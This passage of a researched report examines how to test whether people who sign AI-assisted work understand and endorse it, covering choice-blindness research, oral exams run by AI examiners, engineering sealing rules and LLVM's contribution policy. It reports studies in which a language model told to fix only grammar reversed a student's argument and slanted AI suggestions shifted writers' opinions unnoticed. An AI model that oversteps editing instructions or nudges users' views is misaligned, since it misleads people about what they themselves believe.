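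Signers might do better than the people in the park, who had nothing at stake and were given good reason to trust the page by a magic trick. They might also do worse, because the people in the park had marked an answer that could clash with the reversed one, while a signer who approved an AI system's draft without forming a view has no earlier answer to compare it with.

### Do people really not notice?

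In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues altered people's answers to a political survey during a Swedish election campaign and found that people noticed the changes even less often. The main challenge to these findings came in December 2025 with *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues suspected that many people notice the switch and keep quiet. They switched 8 of 30 pictures, using a computer instead of a magic trick, and afterwards told participants about the switches and asked them to identify the switched pictures.

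| Experiment | What the researchers switched | Noticed at the time | Noticed then or afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues, 2005 | Faces | 13% | 30% |
| Hall and colleagues, 2012 | Moral principles | 34% | 44% |
| Hall and colleagues, 2012 | Moral issues | 49% | 50% |
| Hall and colleagues, 2013 | Political answers | | At most 22% |
| Grassi and colleagues, first experiment | Colour photographs | 56% | 92% |
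| Grassi and colleagues, second experiment | Faces | 60% | 72% |

Ten of the 41 people in the first picture experiment never mentioned a switch during the experiment. All ten said later that they had noticed, and eight said they had given reasons for the wrong picture anyway. Most had assumed that wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Participants' pupils widened at switched pictures they did not report, which supports their accounts.

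People may be less likely to notice the trick and keep quiet about it when the questions concern moral opinions. In the 2012 survey, few people said they had suspected anything, even after the researchers had shown them the trick. But a fluent defence doesn't show endorsement in either case. People who don't notice are sincerely defending a position they never took, while those who notice and carry on are defending it because they think the situation calls for it. An employee whose manager asks about a report may well think the same.

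Defending an answer may also lead people to adopt it. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, 54 people watched a film of a kidnapping, answered questions about it, and then discussed their answers, some of which the researchers had secretly altered. On a second questionnaire, they changed 68 per cent of the altered answers in the direction of the alteration, compared with 19 per cent of the unaltered answers that changed at all. That study tested memories of events, and the evidence on opinions is more mixed. *Depolarizing American voters*, a 2020 study, found that false feedback made people see themselves as more open to the rival candidate, at least momentarily. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, a 2017 study in Argentina, found no change in how people intended to vote.

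In an older line of experiments, people agreed to argue against their own view and then supposedly moved towards what they had argued. Sleegers et al. (2024), who took part in a large attempt to repeat this result, have substantial concerns about its reliability. So a questioner shouldn't assume that defending the work will change the signer's mind. It is still prudent to ask what the signer thinks, and how sure they are, before asking them to justify anything. The questioner may learn something from the signer's confidence that the arguments don't show, because the Argentine participants were less confident in altered answers even when they had missed the alteration.

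The hospital might use the trick as a test, showing the manager a summary with the recommendation reversed to see whether she objects. Hall and colleagues considered a similar rule, that an attitude is real only if the person who holds it would notice it being reversed. They were reluctant to adopt it because it would imply that half of Swedes had no opinion on the most prominent moral issues of the day. An objection from the manager would be mildly reassuring, although she might be remembering the text rather than agreeing with it.

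### Opinions that came from the assistant

AI editing can reverse a person's position without sleight of hand. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave language models essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021. One student had argued that the perks did not outweigh the drawbacks, so America was perhaps not ready. A model instructed to edit only the grammar wrote instead that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. A student who skimmed that version and submitted it would be in much the same position as the people with the clipboard.

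Writers often accept smaller changes. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs giving their views on political proposals. An AI model then wrote its own version of each paragraph, which the writers could edit until it reflected their opinion. They edited only 23 per cent of the AI paragraphs, mostly lightly. They preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 63 per cent of cases, and in about half of those cases they said it reflected their opinion better.

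About 10,000 readers who did not know that AI was involved then rated the paragraphs. They judged the writers of the AI-assisted versions to be 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale. Most writers said they did not want AI to make them seem more extreme. In a follow-up study, warning people about such effects did not reliably change how often they edited the text or preferred it. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that writers may take more care when their job depends on the result. But the experiment is a good reason not to assume that people who approve a draft accept every claim as strongly as it is stated. If a report calls a risk "negligible" and its signer, without the text in front of her, calls it "probably fairly small", she has accepted a weaker claim than the one she signed.

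These writers may have kept their opinions but accepted text that overstated them. Other experiments measured whether people's opinions changed. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society, some with suggestions from a model that favoured one side. In a survey afterwards, people who had written without these suggestions were fairly evenly divided, while 45 per cent of those whose model favoured social media said it is good for society.

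A larger study, described in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, covered more than 2,500 people and topics such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Participants who received slanted suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale, including those who accepted none of the suggestions. A disclaimer that the AI could make mistakes did not prevent this shift. About three-quarters of those with AI support called the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

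An editing history may not show whether a writer endorses the work. A writer who rejected every AI suggestion looks independent, but their opinion may have shifted as much as that of a writer who accepted them. Asking the writer where the opinion came from won't help much either, because people are poor at remembering which ideas were the AI's.

The origin of an opinion doesn't determine whether a person endorses it. People often pick up opinions from slanted newspapers and persuasive friends, and nobody denies that they hold them. If a slanted suggestion leads the manager to a good argument that she then checks and accepts, the recommendation is hers. But people in these experiments had little chance to consider what was influencing them, because most of them thought the suggestions were balanced, and they hardly weighed the view they accepted against the alternative.

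The best test would be to tell the signer that the assistant's suggestions were slanted, present the strongest opposing case, and ask some days later whether they still hold the view. A signer who does can reasonably claim the view as their own, but if they have given it up, it probably owed more to the assistant than to their judgement.

An easier approach is to record the signer's view before the AI system produces anything. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers in the larger study, told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his thoughts. This record gives a questioner something to compare with the final text, but it doesn't stop people from drifting from their original views. The British writers all wrote down their opinions first and still usually preferred the AI's version.

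### Asking defendants whether they agree

American courts have far more experience than universities or employers in questioning people about what they are about to sign. Guilty pleas produce almost 98 per cent of federal criminal convictions, according to a Plea Bargaining Institute brief to the US Supreme Court (2025). Before accepting a plea, the judge must establish that the defendant is making it knowingly and voluntarily. In *McCarthy v. United States* (1969), the Supreme Court held that federal judges must ask the defendant about this directly.

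Most of the questions need only a yes or no. Redlich, Quas and Bettens, in *The Ultimate Legal Fiction*, call this an ineffective way to assess whether a plea is valid. In their data, most defendants who had just pleaded guilty could not fully define words such as "plea", "right" and "appeal". The institute's brief also cites interviews that Allison Redlich and Alicia Summers published in 2012, among other research that casts doubt on what defendants understand. A person can grasp that they are giving up an appeal without being able to define the word well. But these defendants had presumably just told a judge that they understood, so their "yes" was weak evidence that they did.

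*Content and Comprehensibility of Juvenile and Adult Tender-of-Plea Forms* (2015) examined 208 forms used to ask defendants whether they understand their plea, and found them too hard for most defendants to read. Cook (2024) argues in *Compassionless Plea Bargaining* that federal judges often accept pleas without meaningful inquiry.

People also say yes to keep a conversation moving. *Confession to Make*, a study of police interviews, describes an officer asking a British suspect whether he understood that carrying a knife in public is an offence, and then whether he had been aware of that. The suspect answered "Mmm" both times. The second "Mmm" could have been taken as an admission that he had knowingly broken the law, but the officer noticed the problem and checked.

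Courts sometimes require judges to follow up on a defendant's answers. Criminal Legal News reports a case in which a defendant told the judge about his medication and said that his mind wasn't right. The judge continued with general questions and accepted the plea. The federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit held that the judge should have asked more about these statements.

Better questions can't remove the pressure to give the expected answer. Criminal Legal News recounts in a separate article that for years prosecutors made promises to defendants in private, and everyone then told the judge there had been none. Defendants today may face a far longer sentence if they refuse a deal and lose at trial. According to *Understanding Attorneys’ Plea Advice*, 24 per cent of known exonerees had falsely pleaded guilty. This shows that courts sometimes accept guilty pleas from innocent people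 after questioning them, but exonerees are an unusual group, so the figure is not the share of all guilty pleas that are false.

An innocent defendant who accepts a plea deal may sincerely endorse the decision to plead guilty, because it avoids the risk of a long sentence, while rejecting the statement that they committed the crime. Similarly, an employee can endorse signing a report, because it is due today and their manager wants it, without endorsing its contents. A questioner who asks "Are you happy to sign this?" learns only about the decision to sign. They can ask about the contents with "Do you think the recommendation is right?", but an employee under pressure may say yes to both questions.

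One conversation can establish little about whether a person's agreement will last. A defendant in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire told the judge that pleading guilty was in his best interest, adding "I think it's better this way," but later moved to withdraw the plea. This doesn't show that he was insincere at the hearing, since defendants have obvious reasons to reconsider as sentencing approaches.

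### Asking patients to say it back

In medicine, the "teach-back" method replaces the yes-or-no question with an open one. A doctor or nurse explains a treatment, asks the patient to describe it in their own words, and explains again anything the patient gets wrong. *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*, a 2022 review, cites a meta-analysis in which interactive methods, particularly those with feedback or teach-back, appeared to improve surgical patients' comprehension more than leaflets or videos did. The review found few studies of teach-back in surgery, so the size of the benefit there is uncertain.

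Clinicians don't use teach-back much. In a survey cited in the same review, 17 per cent of trainee doctors said they routinely asked patients to explain their discharge plans. *An evaluation of the process of informed consent* found that 88 per cent of medical research staff said they confirmed participants' understanding. Most did so by asking whether there were any questions, and only 35 per cent used teach-back. In an earlier analysis of 82 recorded consent discussions, staff had not confirmed understanding in nearly 83 per cent. The recordings were of different staff, but the contrast suggests that people overestimate how often they check.

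Asking patients "Do you have any questions?" is a poor test of understanding because a patient who has missed something important may not know what to ask. Some patients also feel unable to speak up. In another study that the evaluation cites, 40 per cent of research participants said they had not felt able to ask questions.

Teach-back is a good check of whether a patient understands an operation, since the patient has to explain it in their own words and can't simply agree. It is much less useful for finding out whether the patient wants the operation. A patient may describe the risks perfectly but consent because the surgeon seems busy and the family expects it. To learn about endorsement, the surgeon would have to ask which alternatives the patient considered and what would make them decline, and make declining a real option.

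The same applies to the facilities manager. Asking her "Do you stand by this report?" encourages her to say yes, especially if her own boss asks on the day the report is due. Asking "Which part would you change if you had another week?" makes it easier for her to admit a doubt. She will probably answer more honestly if the person asking has no stake in the deadline and the hospital lets her sign with a written reservation or decline to sign.

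## Oral defences of AI-assisted coursework

Some university teachers now question every student about submitted work as a normal part of the course, without suspecting anyone of misconduct. Their reports are good evidence of how much time this takes and what goes wrong, but much weaker evidence that it correctly identifies which students understand their work.

### Questioning by teachers

In 2025 Chris Schaffer introduced an "oral defence" in his biomedical engineering class at Cornell University. *You won’t be able to AI your way through an oral exam* (Gecker, 2026) describes how his 70 students hand in written problem sets several times a semester. Each student then answers questions from Schaffer or a teaching assistant for 20 minutes, with no devices or paper. The staff grade only the defence, so a student who copied the whole problem set from a chatbot loses no marks if they can explain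 it.

Other teachers at Cornell have tried oral assessments of different lengths. A religious studies professor replaced the final exam with 30-minute conversations, and an engineering professor gives four-minute mock interviews to a class of 180. Gecker reports impressions of these courses but no measured outcomes. Several of Schaffer's students were nervous at first but came to prefer the defence. One said that having to admit ignorance to somebody's face made her realise she should study. Defences could plausibly improve students' study habits, but a few students quoted in a news story may not be typical.

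*Use of Oral Exams* (Brown and Jayakumar, 2026) describes a more structured version at Ohio State University, where 53 materials-engineering students learn to program statistical calculations. Students have a week to solve three problems at home and may use AI. In one problem, they test whether 37 cracks in titanium samples are consistent with an average length of 3.7 millimetres. An examiner then spends about eight minutes questioning each student on one randomly chosen problem. The student explains in plain terms what they did, says how they know the result is reasonable, and changes the code, for example to use a 99 per cent confidence level instead of 90. The last task is hard to pass with a memorised explanation, because the student has to find the right line of code and interpret a new result.

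On the first exam, the instructor gave significantly lower marks than the two teaching assistants. The course had assigned students to examiners at random, so the difference almost certainly came from the examiners. The course then raised the marks of the instructor's students until the averages matched, which made the marking fairer overall but couldn't correct disagreements about individual students. Brown and Jayakumar partly blame their marking criteria, which offered full marks for "deep/robust understanding" but didn't define it. Informal feedback from students was mostly positive.

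A written quiz takes less staff time than an oral defence. *Ensuring Computer Science Learning in the AI Era* (2026) describes a programming course that allowed AI on assignments and followed them with mandatory quizzes. All the students surveyed agreed that this combination helped them learn, and 93 per cent said that being allowed to use AI reduced their stress. However, these opinions don't measure how much the students learned.

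### How an AI examiner works

Sarne and colleagues built a system at Bar-Ilan University that reads each student's program before questioning them. It first generates possible topics from the assignment instructions, and staff delete the unfair ones, about 15 per cent of the total. Each topic specifies which file to look at and what to probe, but contains no question. During the exam, ordinary software without a language model selects a few topics, then an AI examiner picks one and writes a question about particular lines of the student's code.

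In one exam, the student's program had to respond to signals that interrupted it. The examiner asked why the function that received the signals was empty, with all the printing done elsewhere. The student gave practical reasons but missed the main one, which is that printing from inside such a function isn't safe. The answer scored 3 out of 5. After a score of 3, the next question stays at the same difficulty, while 4 or more makes it harder and 2.5 or less makes it easier. The student scored 4 on the second question, then 5 on a hard one about the order of the program's output.

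A second AI model then marked the answers again from the transcript. An average of 4, with at least one hard question, allows an oral score from 90 to 96, and the model gave 91. A third model scores the code without seeing the conversation. The oral score counts for 75 per cent of the final grade and the code for 25 per cent, so a code score of 80 would have given this student a final grade of 88.

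Each of these questions was about something new, so the student's earlier answers mainly affected how hard the later questions were. The examiner repeats a question only if the student hasn't attempted it. It therefore doesn't follow up on a weak answer the way Turing's interrogator followed up on the sonnet.

*Scalable Conversational Assessment* (Challen and Zilles, 2026) describes a typed exam at the University of Illinois that follows up more closely on students' answers. A hidden AI evaluator compares the answers with the marking criteria, then tells a separate AI interviewer whether to ask for more or move on. The interviewer should never receive the criteria or the model answers, so a student can't talk it into revealing them. For example, a student explaining Turing's imitation game gets full credit for volunteering that it involves an interrogator, a person and a machine, but only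 partial credit for mentioning them after the interviewer asks who takes part.

At New York University's Stern business school, an AI agent questions students aloud while they are at home. According to *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, the agent receives a written description of the student's project but can't see the slides or code. It asks about the project and then about a case from the course. Three AI models mark the transcript separately on five criteria, read each other's marks and reasons, and revise their own. One of the models then combines the results into a grade.

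Georgia Tech's Socratic Mind also holds a conversation, with follow-ups such as "Why does this approach work?", but it starts from the teacher's questions rather than the student's submission. *AI-Driven Oral Examinations for Code Assessment* (Tregubov and Traore, 2026), from Dartmouth College, presents a chat-based exam on students' own code but gives no data on how well it works.

### How far to trust the grades

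The three models at NYU gave identical marks on 29 per cent of criteria for the 36 students in the first cohort before they were given each other's reasons, and on 74 per cent afterwards. For the 37 students in the second cohort, agreement rose from 49 to 86 per cent. But, as with human examiners who confer, the later marks are not independent.

The instructor and a teaching assistant also marked all 36 exams from the first cohort. The instructor's marks were closest to those of the most lenient model, but after reading the transcript evidence the other models had quoted, the instructor accepted most of their stricter marks. The instructor may have been too generous, or the models may have been persuasive. Ipeirotis and Rizakos, who ran the course, acknowledge that the comparison was informal and that nobody has yet tested the models' grades against those of experts who mark without seeing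 them.

Challen and Zilles found a more serious disagreement. Eleven students made 41 attempts at their exam, which didn't count towards course grades. When a different AI model re-marked the transcripts after the semester, its grades matched the originals on only 35 per cent of the 40 graded attempts. The original evaluator had given the top grade to 20 attempts, while the new model gave it to 2. Challen and Zilles then marked ten transcripts themselves without seeing the AI grades, and agreed with each other on six.

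The original evaluator seems to have given students credit for the interviewer's hints. When a student gave short answers, the evaluator's guidance could contain terms from the model answer. The interviewer put these terms into its next question, and the student got full credit for confirming them. The Norwegian studies of school exams suggest that human examiners can make the same mistake.

The system had passed a careful set of tests before any student used it. Challen and Zilles had it question AI-simulated students about the "Korvath Procedure", an ecology method they had invented so that a model playing an ignorant student would have no information about it beyond what they supplied. The system gave all 11 simulated students the correct grade and passed all 619 automated checks. But none of the 11 played a student who knew everything and revealed it one fact at a time. When the researchers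 later added one, the system gave it the top grade, so simulated students are useful for testing an examiner only on the kinds of student that somebody has thought to simulate.

The viva simulator in *Using LLMs to support assessment of student work in higher education*, which runs on Google's Gemini model, has no validation data. Its developers publish one conversation, in which one of them, Lyndon Drake, answers questions about an Oxford undergraduate essay he wrote in 2012. The simulator gave a confidence of 95 out of 100 that he was the author. Nobody else took the test, so the result doesn't show whether the simulator would give a lower score to someone who hadn't written the essay.

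No human examiner marked the same students at Bar-Ilan, but the AI exam scores on two different programs can be compared, and they correlated at 0.31. Sarne and colleagues compare this with a study by Ellis and colleagues, where scores from two oral exams given by staff correlated at 0.34, and conclude that the AI exam was roughly as consistent. The AI exams lasted 16 minutes and the staff exams 5. This isn't clear evidence that the AI examiner was worse, even though the AI exams were longer, because typing is slower than talking and some students may have understood one program better than the other.

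### Errors and reactions

Ipeirotis and Rizakos found several faults only after their AI agent had started examining students. In the first cohort, 31 per cent of the turns in which the agent asked a question contained two or more separate questions. Telling the agent to stop was not enough, but an automatic check reduced the figure to 11 per cent in the second cohort. The agent was also bad at choosing cases at random. Given eight cases, it picked the same one in 6 of the first 7 exams. After the instructors removed that case, it favoured another, picking it in 14 of the next 22. Students who noticed the pattern could have prepared for the likely case, so ordinary software now chooses the case.

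At Bar-Ilan, the model that scored the code took points off 148 of 216 students on the third exercise because of a fault in a file the staff had supplied. The staff added 7 points to each affected student's code score. Over the semester, students appealed 23 grades and won 16 times, including all five times they disputed the oral score. Five successful appeals out of 461 graded exams is a low rate, but students whose marks were too high had no reason to appeal.

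Students' opinions were mixed. At NYU, 70 per cent of respondents in the first cohort and 66 per cent in the second agreed that the exam tested their actual understanding. Only 13 per cent of the first cohort would have chosen an AI oral exam over other formats. This rose to 25 per cent in the second cohort, after the instructors had fixed some faults and replaced a cloned professor's voice that students found aggressive. At Bar-Ilan, students who took the AI exam on the first exercise liked it less than they had expected. On the third exercise, when almost everyone had taken one before, ratings rose after the exam. But only about half the students answered both surveys, and they had higher scores than those who did not.

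### What it costs

The table compares the cost of questioning by people and by AI systems. The hours for Cornell and Ohio State are the number of students multiplied by the length of each session, so they leave out preparation and scheduling.

| Course | Students | Format | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cornell, biomedical engineering | 70 | 20 minutes with a teacher or assistant | About 23 staff hours per problem set |
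| Ohio State, materials engineering | 53 | 8 minutes with a teacher or assistant | About 7 staff hours per exam |
| Introductory computing, studied by Ellis and colleagues | 628 | Two 5-minute exams with staff | About 180 staff hours |
| Bar-Ilan, operating systems | 247 | 16 minutes of typing | At most $1.37 in AI fees per exam |
| NYU Stern, second cohort | 37 | About 30 minutes of speech | About $0.96 per exam for AI grading |
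| Illinois, AI literacy | 11 | Roughly 20 to 30 minutes of typing | About $0.27 in AI fees per attempt |

Cornell's defences cost less than the table suggests, because the staff no longer mark the written problem sets. The NYU figure leaves out the voice service, which a $99 monthly subscription covered. A larger course that used up its subscription would pay about $3.40 in total for a 30-minute exam.

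AI fees also leave out staff time. At Bar-Ilan, staff spent about 80 hours building the system, about 40 running it for a semester, and roughly 15 checking topics and sampling the room recordings. The total of about 135 hours is only slightly less than the 146 hours a person would have spent asking questions in the same 546 exams. A human examiner would also have had to read the code and write feedback, so the system probably saved some time even in its first semester. It should save much more in later semesters, because it is already built and most of the remaining work doesn't grow with class size.

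### Live help from another AI system

A student who takes an exam remotely can pass each question to a second AI system and repeat its answer. Follow-up questions work well against memorised answers but poorly against live help, because the second system can answer them too.

NYU students had to record themselves during the exam. Ipeirotis and Rizakos concede that neither the video nor the transcript would expose a fluent student who repeated an AI system's answers naturally. In a typed exam, a student copying such answers wouldn't need to speak fluently. One of the models that re-marked the Illinois transcripts flagged a sharp change of style between a student's casual messages and polished answers. This is a reason for suspicion but not proof, since many people write more carefully when answering exam questions.

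None of these courses measured how often students get live help. The closest evidence comes from Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, where about a quarter of the participants told not to use AI did so even after stricter warnings. Those participants were doing programming tasks for a study. Students in an oral exam have more to gain from cheating but also more to lose, so their rate could be higher or lower.

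Questioning people in person removes the easiest ways to get help. Schaffer's students at Cornell bring no devices. Bar-Ilan's students type at locked workstations, and Challen and Zilles tried their exam on locked computers under supervision. Small wearable devices could still reach an exam room, so no format rules out help completely. Banning devices also limits what an examiner can ask, since students at Ohio State needed their computers to change the code. A locked computer with only the necessary software allows that kind of question. But students lose the freedom to choose when and where to take the exam, which NYU's students praised most. Challen and Zilles suggest using unsupervised conversations for practice and supervised ones for credit.

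### Whether students study differently

Teachers who question every student often hope that expecting questions will make students study their work more closely. Most of the evidence for this comes from surveys. The Learning Lab's *ai-augmented-oral-assignment-design* describes a pilot at Harvard in which students gave short talks on course topics drawn from a deck of cards, then answered ungraded questions from an AI system. Of 74 students surveyed, 86 per cent said preparing had deepened their understanding, though only 55 per cent would choose the format again. At Bar-Ilan, students agreed more strongly after the third exercise than before it that preparing for the exam deepened their understanding of their code. The students may well be right, but they can't easily tell how much they would have learned without the exam.

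On each of the first two exercises at Bar-Ilan, one group of students expected the AI exam and a comparison group expected only automatic tests of their code. But those tests were too easy to show whether expecting questions made a difference.

*Socratic Mind* (Lee, Hung and colleagues, 2025; published in a journal in 2026) compared students in a large online computing course who used Georgia Tech's tool with students who didn't. Georgia Tech reports that users' quiz scores improved significantly more, especially among weaker students. But the researchers didn't assign the tool at random. According to Sarne and colleagues, using it was an optional assignment for extra credit, 147 of the 579 students never tried it, and the analysis covered only 171. Students who do optional work may be more motivated than their classmates and might have improved more without the tool.

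Reboot Foundation's *Using AI to Bring Back Oral Exams and Deepen Critical Thinking* (2026) reports that students who used the tool improved their critical thinking, but the study found only that students thought they had improved. *Scaling Socratic Dialogue with Generative AI* (Lee, Yilmaz Soylu and colleagues, 2026) also relies partly on students' reflections, and the most engaged students were especially likely to describe benefits.

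A large course could fairly easily test how expecting an oral defence affects studying. Before each assignment, the teacher could tell a randomly chosen half of the class that they will have to defend it, and later give everyone the same supervised test on the material. Testing whether examiners pass the right people is harder, because somebody has to know in advance who understands the work. Researchers could arrange this with real people by teaching Challen and Zilles's invented procedure thoroughly to some volunteers and giving others only a polished summary to memorise. They could then see which volunteers the human and AI examiners pass.

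## Professional rules and court cases that test signers by questioning

Some professions require people who sign work to be able to answer questions about it. The clearest example is Florida's rule for engineers, which the state adopted in 1980 and last amended in 2009, according to the Florida Administrative Code's *61G15-18.011 Definitions*. The rule predates generative AI, but it still appears in the Florida Board of Professional Engineers' *61G15, F.A.C* (2026).

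### Florida's test for engineers

An engineer in Florida must keep "responsible charge" of the work, which means controlling the engineering decisions, either by making them or by supervising the people who do. Before using somebody else's recommendation, the engineer has to judge whether it is valid and whether that person was qualified to make it. The engineer may include a standard detail from a design manual, but only after analysing it enough to be sure that it suits the job.

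The rule includes a four-part test of whether an engineer had this control. Under the first part, the engineer must be able to answer questions about the decisions made during the work in enough detail to "leave little doubt" about their proficiency and involvement. The questions could concern design criteria, building codes, methods of analysis, the choice of materials, the cost of alternatives or effects on the environment. The engineer must also be able to explain what they controlled and how. They only have to show that they made the decisions and knew enough to make them, not defend them as they would against an opponent.

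The table uses invented questions to apply all four parts to Engineer A, the environmental engineer who took only a cursory look at AI-generated design plans.

| Part of the test | What the board might ask Engineer A |
|---|---|
| Can answer detailed questions about the engineering decisions | Why this pump and not a smaller one? Which local code sets the clearance around it? |
| Is completely in charge of the engineering, and satisfied with it | Which parts of the AI system's draft did you reject? |
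| Can review the design at any time during its development | When did you first see the layout, and what could you still have changed? |
| Knows the abilities of the technical staff, and is satisfied that they are sufficient | How had you tested the drafting tool before relying on it? |

Engineer A would probably struggle with all four questions. The missing safety features suggest that A had not checked the plans against the local code. The last question extends the rule to software, although the rule refers only to personnel, but the reason for the rule applies equally to both. A would have had no answer to that question, having never used the drafting tool before.

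Florida requires engineers to be "satisfied with" the engineering, which is close to endorsing it and goes beyond understanding it. It also requires them to have been involved in the work. That is harder to establish by questioning, because an engineer can study finished plans afterwards, so the board would also need records, such as early drafts with the engineer's corrections.

Florida's "little doubt" standard is demanding. If a panel is 70 per cent sure that an engineer understood the design, it still has considerable doubt, which counts against the engineer under Florida's wording. A university that decides on the balance of probabilities would clear a student on similar evidence. The stricter standard is reasonable in a profession whose mistakes can kill people, but it makes competent engineers who explain themselves badly more likely to fail. The rule also doesn't specify a number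 of questions or marking criteria, or require a second examiner. Evidence from medicine suggests that two board members who questioned the same engineer separately might well disagree.

A separate rule in the Florida Administrative Code, *Use of Computer Software and Hardware* (1993), makes engineers responsible for the results of any software they use in their work, with no exception for software they don't understand. An engineer could therefore answer every question convincingly and still be responsible for an error in the program's output.

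### Reviewing a finished design

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) seems stricter than Florida about when an engineer must become involved. Florida lets an engineer review and approve decisions proposed by others before anyone carries them out. NSPE's *Responsible Charge* requires the engineer to be active from conception to completion, and reviewing documents after someone else has prepared them is not enough. On this view, Engineer A could not have met this requirement by studying the AI-generated plans for a week before sealing them.

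Engineers were arguing about how closely they must review plans before sealing them long before AI could draft plans. NSPE's *Responsible Charge and Sealing Drawings* describes a case from 1986, in which a chief engineer sealed his staff's plans because he trusted them and had too many projects to review each design in detail. The society's ethics board found this unethical. Many engineers objected that firms normally worked this way, and in 1990 the board relaxed its view, allowing engineers to seal other people's plans after directing the work and checking the plans in "some detail". The board did not want to set an impossible standard, but it left engineers to decide how much detail was enough.

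In a more recent case from the same opinion, a public agency chose a repair method for each stretch of its underground pipes and hired a firm to draw the plans. It then asked the firm's engineer to seal them. The engineer was qualified to design such repairs and had reviewed the drawings, but had made none of the decisions and had never received the data on the pipes' condition. The board concluded that sealing the plans would be unethical.

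Asking the engineer why a particular stretch needed a particular repair would have exposed the problem, because the engineer could only have answered that the agency had chosen it. Someone who signs an AI-generated plan may know just as little, but can ask the AI system for a reason and will almost certainly get one, good or bad. The questioner therefore has to ask about that reason too, for example by asking what the condition data would have to show for a different repair to be better.

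NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, the board's opinion on Engineer A, compares using AI to giving a problem to an engineering intern. The engineer should set the guidelines and constraints, challenge the recommendations and understand the results. The board also recalled a 1998 case about a CD-ROM advertised as letting engineers with no experience design a highway by clicking on "Highways". An engineer bought it and began offering design services in a field he knew nothing about, which the board found unethical. Engineer A was competent, so the board objected to A's poor oversight of the plans.

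The opinion is hard to reconcile fully with the society's position on late review. A reviewed the report only after the AI system had drafted it, yet the board accepted that the report had remained under A's direction and control. It criticised A instead for giving the client's information to the AI system without permission and for leaving out technical citations. The board may have reached that view about control because A had observed the site for over a year and checked the report thoroughly. If so, what A knew and did mattered more than the timing of the review, which makes questioning a better test than the society's definition implies.

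NSPE's *Equipment Design Certification* recommends asking the signer directly. Engineer M, who manages a public building, had followed the design of a new piece of equipment and knew who had worked on each part. The state's paperwork then named the design professional as Engineer B, whom M had never heard of. B's firm specialised in electrical work, but the equipment also needed mechanical and structural engineering. M suspected that B had signed without doing any engineering.

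The ethics board thought M had good reason to be concerned but too little evidence to reach a conclusion, because B might have studied the design without M's knowledge. It advised M to ask B and the manufacturer what B's role was, and then to consider filing a complaint with the licensing board. That order is sensible because a short conversation could clear B or make the suspicion much stronger. The board also noted that some states let engineers seal work they have "critically examined and evaluated". In those states, B might have needed to show only a thorough review.

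### Code review at LLVM

LLVM, a programming-tools project, went through several versions of its AI policy before making contributors' ability to answer questions central to it. Reid Kleckner, who drafted the policy, explained the change in the discussion thread *LLVM AI tool policy*. An earlier draft borrowed from Fedora, another software project, and relied on the vague idea of "owning the contribution". Kleckner replaced this with a requirement that people review their contributions and be prepared to answer questions about them, because he wanted nobody to tell a reviewer, "I don't know, an LLM did it".

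In January 2026, Kleckner reported positive feedback from the project's council in *Strengthen our quality standards and connect AI contribution policy to it* (2026). He closed the proposal three days later, according to *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* (2026). It's FOSS reported that the policy was in force in *Open Source Project LLVM Says Yes to AI-Generated Code*.

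Under the policy, contributors must label work that contains substantial AI-generated content. LLVM also strongly recommends that they write the description of each change themselves, covering the reasons for it, how it works and anything they are unsure about. A reviewer can then compare the description with the contributor's later answers. The policy bans AI agents that act without human approval. It also forbids using AI on problems set aside for beginners, which are meant to teach newcomers how the code works.

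A maintainer who thinks a contribution breaks the policy pastes in a standard reply asking for more justification. The maintainer may also label the contribution "extractive", meaning it would take more time to review than it is worth. If the contributor doesn't improve it, moderators can lock the conversation. Under a draft from August 2025, repeat offenders could be banned from the project. Commenting on that draft, Kleckner (2025) preferred to leave such decisions to the moderators' discretion rather than "hammer out objective, crystal-clear rules".

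The policy describes how maintainers should respond to violations but gives no figures on how often they do. A count of rejected contributions would be weak evidence of whether contributors understand their work, because maintainers might reject a huge change that its contributor understands perfectly if nobody has time to read it, or accept a tiny, useful fix from someone who doesn't know why it works.

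Developers objected from both sides. One commenter on an earlier draft, in the thread subtitled *start small, no slop*, wanted to ban AI altogether because it already took up reviewers' time and nobody could tell whether its output breached somebody's licence. Another developer, in the later thread, complained that the policy would shut out non-programmers who wanted to contribute AI-assisted code. This is true, and probably intended. If a contributor can't explain a change, the maintainers have to work out for themselves whether it is safe, and much of the world's software depends on LLVM.

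Another commenter worried about contributors who forward reviewers' questions to a language model. The commenter assumed the policy prohibited this, and said it would waste even more of a reviewer's time than an honest "I don't know".

A reviewer can sometimes rely less on the contributor's answers. The policy's example is a change submitted with a proof from Alive2, a program that checks whether a change to LLVM's optimisations preserves the code's behaviour. Such a proof is better evidence of correctness than a fluent explanation, though reviewers may still want to ask why anyone needs the change.

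LLVM has also made an exception for a bot that uses language models to help maintain certain build files. During the earlier debate, one developer had asked for a formal way to approve automated tools for small maintenance jobs, with people checking each tool's output during a trial period. Others replied that the project could deal with exceptions as they arose. Questioning a signer makes little sense for routine changes like these, where the project can judge the tool by its results.

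### Research talks and hiring

The organisers of STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, expected between 1,200 and 1,600 submissions for 2027, up from about 800 in each of the two previous years. They received more, and STOC's public list contains 1,665 papers. Each paper needs a video in which an author explains it.

STOC reports that its 99-member programme committee voted to adopt the new rules after intense debate. Authors may submit at most five papers each and can no longer be anonymous, partly so that they have to stand behind their work. The committee expects the videos to be particularly useful when reviewers suspect that AI generated a paper and that its authors don't understand it well enough to present it.

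If every video lasts 25 minutes, watching them all once would take about 694 hours, or seven hours for each committee member. STOC doesn't require reviewers to watch them, but it treats a paper as withdrawn if the authors don't upload a video by the deadline. This requirement may deter people who could not explain their paper for 20 minutes, even if nobody watches the videos.

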